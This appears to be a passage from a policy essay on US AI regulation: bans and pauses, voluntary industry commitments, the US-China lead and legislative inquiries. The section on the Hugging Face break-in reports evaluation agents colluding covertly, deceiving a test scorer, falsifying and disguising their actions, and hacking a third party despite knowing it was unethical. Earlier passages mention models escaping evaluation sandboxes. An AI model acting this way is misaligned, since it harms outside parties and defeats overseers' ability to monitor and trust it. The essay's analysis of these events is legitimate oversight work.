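If that is right, an assessment is the wrong remedy, because measuring a danger does not provide a way to control it. Evan Hubinger had conceded in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. An estimate that the chance of extinction was 10%, or 2%, would not make the builders any better able to remove it. Assessors also could not settle the matter by testing a finished system, because somebody would have to build it first.

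Recent accidents lend some support to this last point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar escapes. In each case, the harm happened during testing. A system far cleverer than its testers could do more damage while escaping, or might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

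The argument for a broad pause is strong if superintelligence is near and control is out of reach. It is weaker if researchers can learn to control such systems by working on slightly less capable models, because a pause would stop much of that work. Nobody has shown which is true. Sanders would say the burden of proof lies with the builders, which seems fair given their own estimates of the risk.

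The ban's definitions are also a problem. WLRN reports that the bill, according to a summary, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Matching humans is a far lower standard than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and whether a system meets it depends on the task. Frontier models already outperform nearly everyone at mathematics, yet they make mistakes in ordinary office work that a careful employee would catch.

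The bill would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as the libertarian magazine Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). A ban needs a list of this sort because otherwise it would apply only once a company had built the forbidden system, and a system able to overthrow a government might be hard to confiscate. But every trait on the list has to be absent from products that Congress wants to keep legal, and according to Reason's headline, the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That would be easier to defend, though frontier models already write much of their developers' code and the law would have to specify how much of this help to allow.

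A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, wants to go further and halt all frontier AI development. In early December it launched a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which called on Washington and Moscow to stop together. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But a pause tied to new rules would be hard to end, because Congress would first have to agree on those rules, and it has agreed on very little.

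Fetterman and McCormick want any assessment to accept, first, that the AI revolution is inevitable. Sanders and Casar reject that premise. In their view, a panel bound by it would have decided the main question before it met. They object less to the premise that people only partly understand AI, which is a large part of why they want to stop.

### Voluntary commitments and existing law

The September accord is the fullest written version of the view that AI companies can police themselves. The signatories were Trump, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

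Each company promises four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and ensures that the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

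The accord's design is sensible, since large public companies control their accounts in much the same way. But the law requires those companies to have their accounts audited, investors can read the results, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The wording quoted by The Tribune does not require an AI company to publish an audit, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model. The company's own board makes the final decision. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

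When reporters asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." There are better arguments for his position. Developers know their models better than any agency could, and they can change a safeguard in days, while Congress may take years to correct a bad statute. They also have customers who will leave if a product causes problems. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested rules set by the industry itself and perhaps a certificate like those for quality management, which would at least help buyers compare companies.

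Customers are a weak check on harm to other people, though. A business that was happy with OpenAI's products had little reason to drop them because of what happened to Hugging Face.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told companies that wanted regulation to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", CBS News reported. A company acting alone doesn't need permission, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown may need some legislation if it is joint. Warner has suggested that the industry might need an exemption just to talk about safety, and one idea before Congress is a waiver for companies that coordinate on safety standards.

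Libertarians tend to prefer self-regulation, more because they fear regulatory capture than because they admire the companies. An industry's leading firms know more than the agency that oversees them, lobby it constantly and offer its staff their next jobs. The public has more at stake in total, but each person has too little at stake to pay attention. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open.

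Capture can also work through costs. If every developer had to buy a $10 million audit, the expense would equal 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.05% for one that takes in $20 billion. The larger company might dislike the expense but still benefit if the requirement drove a competitor from the market.

The Cato Institute objects to Cantwell's outline. It expects the cost of detailed disclosure rules to hurt smaller businesses and entrench incumbents. It also fears that mandatory audits before release would grow into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines, and would threaten free speech and innovation. It prefers the voluntary guidance that NIST develops with industry and revises continuously.

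The companies have given some grounds for this suspicion. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company that asks for rules may well hope to write them. But Lehane also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", and AI-related shares fell around the world when industry leaders called for a slower pace. Investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to be profitable. Trump also thought regulation would hurt the companies, writing that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He and those who suspect regulatory capture both oppose new rules, but their reasons conflict, because the same rule can hardly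 ruin the leading companies and also protect them from competition.

Careful drafting can answer the objection's concern about small firms. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only the handful of companies that spend heavily on AI research and leaves startups alone. It is harder to keep a large company and its overseer from becoming friendly. But this problem does not favor the accord, because each signatory finds its own auditor and reports to its own directors, so it is closer to its overseers from the start than most captured industries become.

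Some people on the left also rely on existing law, but for a different reason. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, argued in 2023 that AI is not exempt from existing laws. If laws against fraud, discrimination, monopoly and dangerous products already apply to AI, the government's main task is to enforce them. A new statute could make matters worse if companies accepted light duties in exchange for protection from state laws. Trump also says the government's existing powers are adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, but he encourages the companies to police themselves.

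Existing law works best where one party has plainly wronged another, as when a lender's software discriminates against an applicant. It works poorly for rogue agents. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who access computers intentionally, and a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who intended what an agent did. Victims can sue only after the harm is done, and some Democrats think suing is too hard. One of them floated a House draft on 7 October to make it easier to win damages from AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

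Fetterman and McCormick agree with Trump about the race with China, and McCormick shares the libertarians' distaste for a comprehensive rulebook. Unlike this camp, the two senators think the accord is only a start and that more will be required. The gap is small on frontier models, because the signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law, and neither they nor the senators named a date. The gap is wider on children, where the senators want national age thresholds and the Cato Institute warns that youth-safety laws of the kind Cantwell favours often violate the Constitution.

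| Position | First step | Binding? | View of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetterman and McCormick | A bipartisan assessment of AI's risks | No legal force specified | An existential race that America must win |
| Binding safety law | Testing, audits or a duty of care for frontier developers | Yes | Divided: Cruz stresses the race, Warner cooperation |
| Ban or pause | Outlaw superintelligence and pause development | Yes | Secondary to the danger of losing control of AI |
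| Voluntary commitments and existing law | Companies carry out the September accord | Only where existing law applies | For Trump and Johnson, a race that hasty rules could lose |

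## Whether safety rules would cost the US its lead over China

Fetterman and McCormick write that if the United States cedes AI leadership to China, "we risk surrendering our way of life", the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reports. They also want some guardrails, and they do not say in the quoted lines that safety rules would give China the lead. Opponents of regulation do make that claim, which Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls the main argument against regulating AI.

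The argument combines four claims: the US and China are in a race, the American lead is small, safety rules would shrink it, and losing it would be a disaster. Someone who agrees that losing the lead would be a disaster can still support strict testing if the lead is large or the tests are quick.

Hardly anyone in Congress disputes that the US is in an AI race with China. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reports that Ted Cruz was warning against ceding AI leadership to China as early as 2016. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that his colleagues kept invoking the race and asked what strategies they had. Experts told Mollenkamp that they saw no finish line, so it is hard to say what winning would mean.

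### How far ahead the United States is

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Those figures stop at about the end of 2025. For early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. It may overstate the gap a little, because some Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, do not release the weights of their best models.

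*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the US in open-weight models.

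Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict this. It found that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Much of the conflict comes from the units used. Epoch's eight points are only about 5% of a score of 150, but they represent months of work. The two sources also disagree on the facts, since Stanford counted several changes of leader since early 2025 and Epoch counted none.

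The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be nearer the truth. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open models were also improving faster, according to the trend Mozilla fitted. Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

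The American advantage in chips looks much larger. In November 2025 McCormick cosponsored a resolution on American dominance in AI. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025) says that the United States has between 43 and 120 times as much computing power as China. The range is wide and comes from people arguing for export controls, but even the low end is a bigger lead than the gap of a few months between the two countries' models would suggest. A follower needs less compute than a leader because it does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

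Private AI investment is similarly lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The comparison leaves out Chinese state funding.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, cited its new coal plants as a sign that America was about to lose the AI race. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips, but it would help much more if Chinese factories could make enough advanced ones.

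### What a review would cost in months

Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point US lead from early 2026 amounts to almost seven months. The 45-day review period in Mark Warner's bill would use up about 1.7 points, or a little over a fifth of that lead. The 30 days in Demis Hassabis's plan would use up about a seventh.

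However, Epoch itself estimated the same gap at four months. To gain eight points in that time, the frontier would have to advance at 24 points a year. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. A company that has just released a much better model may be eight points ahead of a rival that has caught up with its previous model, which may be only four months old.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways of handling the jumps. Dating the lag from the nearest leading model above the follower's score makes it look too short, while dating it from the nearest one below makes it look too long. The blogger prefers the third way, which is to fit smooth lines to both sets of models. Raschka's method is the kind that tends to make the lag look short.

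| Estimate of the lead | Days | Days left after a 45-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eight index points at 14 points a year | 209 | 164 |
| Average lag of open-weight models, early 2026 | about 122 | about 77 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 | 48 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 | 19 |

The US keeps its lead in every row, though only barely in the last. The delay also doesn't grow with each model, provided that a company's researchers keep working on the next one while the government tests the current one. With a 45-day review, a company that would have released models on 1 March and 1 July releases them on 15 April and 15 August, each 45 days late.

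The review could set developers back by less than 45 days, since they already spend some time testing and could do part of it alongside the government. They could also keep using the model internally during the review. The setback would be longer if a model failed, or if testing took the best engineers away from other work. A six-month pause in development would use up nearly all of the longest lead in the table and exceed each of the others.

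A review just before release would reduce the US lead only slightly because it wouldn't interfere with development, but it would come too late to prevent accidents during testing, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Rules strict enough to prevent such accidents would have to apply while a company is still developing a model, and they would probably reduce the lead more.

The conversion from points to months has other limits. It assumes a steady rate of progress and covers only models that the public can use. The scores average many abilities, so two models with equal scores may differ greatly in a skill that matters to an army or a hacker. The conversion also doesn't measure how quickly each country puts AI to use. Mozilla counted seven Chinese-built open-weight models among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of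 models.

The length of a lead in months also doesn't show how much the lead is worth. In early December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. This is a good argument for the senators' side, because a few months' notice could let defenders replace a weak code before attackers can break it. It also supports a review before release, which would give defenders some of that notice.

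### Chips, the cloud and distillation

Some measures could protect the lead without loosening any safety rule. The oldest is export control, through which the United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A developer can spend 45 days on tests regardless of which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so the two policies do not conflict.

Both parties broadly support such controls. At a Senate hearing in June, members from each side discussed tightening them, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026). They disagree about how strict the controls should be. The Trump administration has allowed exports of some less advanced AI chips, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused it of using the controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks.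 Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, described two theories to Mollenkamp, one of stopping China from developing the technology and the other of making it depend on American products. Selling chips to China advances the second aim but undermines the first. Meeks's committee also approved a bill to make certain chips verify their location, in case a buyer diverts them.

Chinese companies can get around these controls by renting the restricted chips. A company can open an account with a cloud provider that has the chips in a data center outside China, upload its code and data, train a model there and download the result. McCormick's Remote Access Security Act would block this route. Enforcing it would be harder than stopping shipments of chips, because a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and the provider, which sees only an account, would have to find out who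 was really behind it.

McCormick also wants a continued crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets some of the strong model's ability without paying for all the research behind it. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

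In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies. It hinted at sanctions and at banning American firms from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected in a public letter against restricting open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Inc. Russia reported.

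Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that distillation could explain only a small part of Kimi K3's strength and that Chinese companies are very good at building models. If so, a crackdown on distillation would slow them only a little. If distillation matters more than that, reviewing an American model before release would also slow its imitators, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot yet use. A 45-day delay would then shrink the lead by less than 45 days.

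A wider lead leads to more caution only if someone chooses to use it that way. Dario Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and that the country should therefore keep its lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. She suspects that the implicit answer is always "further", so getting ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. Her suspicion seems right to me only about people who refuse to say how large a lead would be enough.

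 A senator who said, for example, that a six-month lead was enough to justify a 45-day review would have answered her.

### What losing the lead would mean

McCormick said in July that if China wins the AI race, it will gain military, economic and technological supremacy. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Joe Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated AI worldwide, its models would carry the Communist Party's values into other countries.

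These dangers would come from Chinese dominance, which is much more than a short Chinese lead. China has been four to 14 months behind the US since 2023 without losing its own way of life. A few months could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself, because the leader's advantage might then grow too fast for anyone to keep up. But Jacob Coxon and others fear that nobody would be in control in that situation.

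Mark Beall told the House committee on competition with China that the United States is in two races. One is for commercial dominance, including the military and geopolitical edge it brings, and he wants America to win it through faster construction, wider use and deregulation. The other is towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation, and he said it "cannot be won – only survived". He would keep American technology out of Chinese hands, but he is open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a deal if each side could verify what the other was doing.

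Beall's account explains how someone can be a hawk on China and still want limits on AI. But it is hard to apply in practice because the same companies are running both races, often with the same models, and a system that writes software for customers can also help build its successor. A rule for the second race would therefore slow the first somewhat. Fetterman and McCormick do not distinguish between the races in the quoted lines, and their "existential stakes" could refer to either.

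Warner takes the commercial race seriously too. In March he called a moratorium on data centers "idiocy" because it would give China an edge, according to Axios. But he thinks guardrails would help America keep its lead. Without them, he told ARLnow (2026), populists on the left and right could shut innovation down. This is a reasonable guess about politics, given that 80% of respondents in a March Quinnipiac poll were concerned about AI. Amy Klobuchar, who wants a legal duty of care for frontier developers, cosponsored the same resolution on American dominance as McCormick.

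The opposite view is that many small regulatory burdens add up and weaken the country. Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, warned that AI mandates would harm competitiveness and national security, and asked Congress for a moratorium on them. He has a point about companies that must satisfy dozens of conflicting state laws, but his argument is weaker against a single federal test for a handful of very rich developers.

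Other critics think the race is mostly a pretext. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), Paul Barrett writes that the China argument "makes no sense upon close scrutiny". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, accepts that the competition is real but says people use it to "unlock" policies that Congress ought to judge on their merits, such as preemption of state laws. Members of Congress have cited the race to support coal plants, environmental waivers for mineral refineries and tighter chip exports.

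That list shows that the argument is too easy to use, but it may still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. The better test is to estimate how many months each policy would add to or take from the US lead, which few people who invoke the race do.

### China's own rules and the Trump–Xi talks

American rules would reduce the US lead less if China had comparable ones. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese regulators were already assessing AI models before release, partly to check that their output fitted socialist values. It also reported that regulators had dropped some of the most demanding requirements after companies objected. These checks largely concern political content, so they are not closely comparable to tests for cyber or biological dangers.

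China has recently moved toward stricter AI rules. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, according to Inc. Russia.

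Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some performance for safety while competing with US companies. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing material on them from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool than before.

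Plans and essays are weak evidence of what China will enforce. In *Bernie the Dupe*, Butler rejects any collaboration with Beijing on AI, recalling that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and complied only when faced with credible American force. That history supports Beall's condition that a deal include verification at least as strongly as it supports rejecting a deal. Verifying an AI agreement could be harder than counting missiles, because a data center looks much the same from outside whatever model it is training.

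After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country may build.

The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's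 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

A joint limit would largely remove the objection that safety rules give China the lead, because both countries would slow down. The announcements from September and November do not include one. For now, supporters of an American safety rule have to justify any slowdown it causes on the assumption that Chinese developers will keep going.

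## Whether an assessment would lead to a law

Fetterman and McCormick did not specify who would carry out their assessment. Congress has several options, which differ greatly in what the assessors could learn and in whether an AI company would have to cooperate.

Party leaders can appoint a task force of members of Congress within days. The members can invite witnesses and read what people choose to send them, but they usually can't compel testimony, and they have no way to test a model. A select committee is stronger because the House or Senate creates it by a vote and can let it subpoena documents and witnesses. Its members also vote on any bill that follows.

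An independent commission works outside Congress. A statute sets its size, budget and deadline, and party leaders normally pick its members, who can include scientists and former officials. The commission can hire staff with security clearances, but it can demand a company's records only if the statute gives it that power. McCormick has already proposed a commission for robotics, a related technology. In June 2026 he introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act with another Republican, Todd Young, and two Democrats, John Hickenlooper and Martin Heinrich, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senator calls for national commission on robotics* (2026). That bill would be an obvious template for the assessment the op-ed requests.

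A standing government body can test how a model responds to attempted misuse, which a commission generally can't do. The Commerce Department has a small one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. ArcaMax reported that Trump issued an executive order in 2026 to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Under a voluntary system, testers see only the models that companies send them, and a company with something to hide can decline.

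Tests required by statute would remove that choice. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would use what developers submitted to judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" were. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) warns that the department could then nationalise the technology, which would discourage anyone from building it. That objection is to what the government might do with the findings, and a bill could require the tests without granting such a power. But anyone who wants a mandatory assessment would have to persuade Congress to pass a law before the assessment could begin.

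### What earlier assessments achieved

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through its annual defence bill in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. It published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021, along with draft wording that Congress could use in bills.

Many of the commissioners' recommendations became law, mostly as parts of later defence bills. Congress moved the Pentagon's AI centre up the hierarchy, so that its director reported to the deputy secretary of defence, and set up a task force to plan shared computing power for researchers. The commissioners also backed federal money for chip factories, which Congress approved in 2022, although many others supported that idea too.

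The commission is the best precedent for the two senators, and it shares their premise about China. But most of its proposals that Congress adopted involved spending money or reorganising the government, so its success is weak evidence that Congress would listen to assessors who wanted to restrict private companies.

The Senate's own attempt went worse. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" with Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. Technology executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators in private. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and safeguards for it, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

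Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that the Senate never released a comprehensive public record of Schumer's closed-door forums, and that the report that followed had little on guardrails. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, safeguards for high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked him in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead, think the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure because the press and the public didn't learn enough to see a need for action.

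Closed meetings probably made it easier to do nothing, but secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The national security commission also met largely in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings, yet it got far more into law.

House leaders then appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. Jay Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chairman. In December the task force published more than 80 recommendations on subjects from energy to health care. It preferred to regulate AI sector by sector and in small steps.

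No law on frontier models followed. The main AI law of the next few months was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it in June 2024, six months before the task force reported.

The task force did teach some legislators the subject, but members of both parties heard the same evidence for ten months and evidently came away wanting quite different laws. Obernolte and another member, Scott Franklin, went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of the largest developers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who also served on the task force, later proposed halting new data centers.

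Hickok and Rotenberg point to the 9/11 Commission as a better model, because its members held public hearings even on matters of national security. It is also the best example of a bipartisan inquiry that led quickly to a major law. The commissioners, five from each party, could issue subpoenas. They reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies under a new director. But they were investigating an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people, and the victims' families campaigned hard for their recommendations. An AI commission would have no such disaster or campaign behind it, and the closest event so far, the break-in at Hugging Face, killed nobody.

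### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests for AI agents. Each test gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to break in and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they all installed software through the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with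 an impossible task used the store to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive it. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to attack, and others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would help the group learn about the scorer.

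The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make the company's server return unrelated files. By the afternoon another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for some hours joined quickly. They recognised in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task.

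OpenAI had never included the check that they were trying to beat.

OpenAI also didn't know that any of this was happening. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruders had affected its own data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. It publicly took responsibility the next day. It later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it has since expanded its monitoring.

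The investigation was thorough in some ways but badly constrained in others. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over several visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), so the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, a model that had been responsible for about 5% of the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

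An internal research model accounted for the other 95%. OpenAI had made this model inaccessible, so the investigators could not query it. The agreed scope left out three questions a legislator would want answered: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR was satisfied that it had removed nothing important without a note saying so. METR took no payment for the work. Its staff said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with a legal right to the records would not have needed an invitation, and so would not have had to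 weigh that concern.

Fetterman and McCormick are therefore right about "the limits of our understanding", as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette quotes them, but those limits have different causes. There may not yet be a good scientific explanation of why so many agents helped one another cheat. Other gaps exist because a private company decided which questions outsiders could ask, and Congress could close those gaps with an ordinary statute.

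### Whether to study or to test first

McCormick argued in July against a comprehensive rulebook, partly because "too much remains unknown". The events of that month give his argument some support. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder described the agents as having broken in to steal solutions to the test, but in late August METR found that they had mostly been trying to understand the scorer. More importantly, OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a test tied to release would not have applied to it.

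California had already made a mistake of this kind. In September 2025 it adopted a law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million. The Hindustan Times reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident because it happened during an evaluation. Legislators who had studied how AI companies work might have seen that a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

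Still, the inquiry behind these findings took about a month, and the researchers relied on OpenAI's records. A commission without access to such records would have known little more than what newspapers had reported. In late July, just before the inquiry began, METR had urged companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, ideally by outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Congress could require such logs and investigations without first agreeing on the odds of human extinction.

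Supporters of immediate testing see the same lack of knowledge as a reason to require tests now. Governments require clinical trials because nobody knows in advance whether a new drug is safe, and few people would argue that Congress should have waited for the results before requiring the trials. A testing law would also produce the evidence that an assessment needs.

The comparison with drugs is flawed because an AI system, unlike a drug, can try to find out how a test measures success. The agents at OpenAI did this, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain actions that they deliberately disguised. Those cases were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A pass on a compulsory test might therefore reassure people more than it should.

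The break-in also happened during a test. If the government required every developer to test its models for hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, models would have more chances to escape. A sensible testing law would have to set rules for how developers contain and monitor models during the tests, and cover models that developers only use internally.

AI could advance considerably while Congress waited for an assessment. The national security commission took 31 months from its creation to its final report. A commission created in January 2027 and working at the same pace would report in August 2029, after Trump's presidency and Fetterman's current term had both ended. If the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at its recent pace, it would gain roughly 36 points in those 31 months, more than four times the gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. The assessors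 could shorten the wait by publishing interim findings, as the national security commission did.

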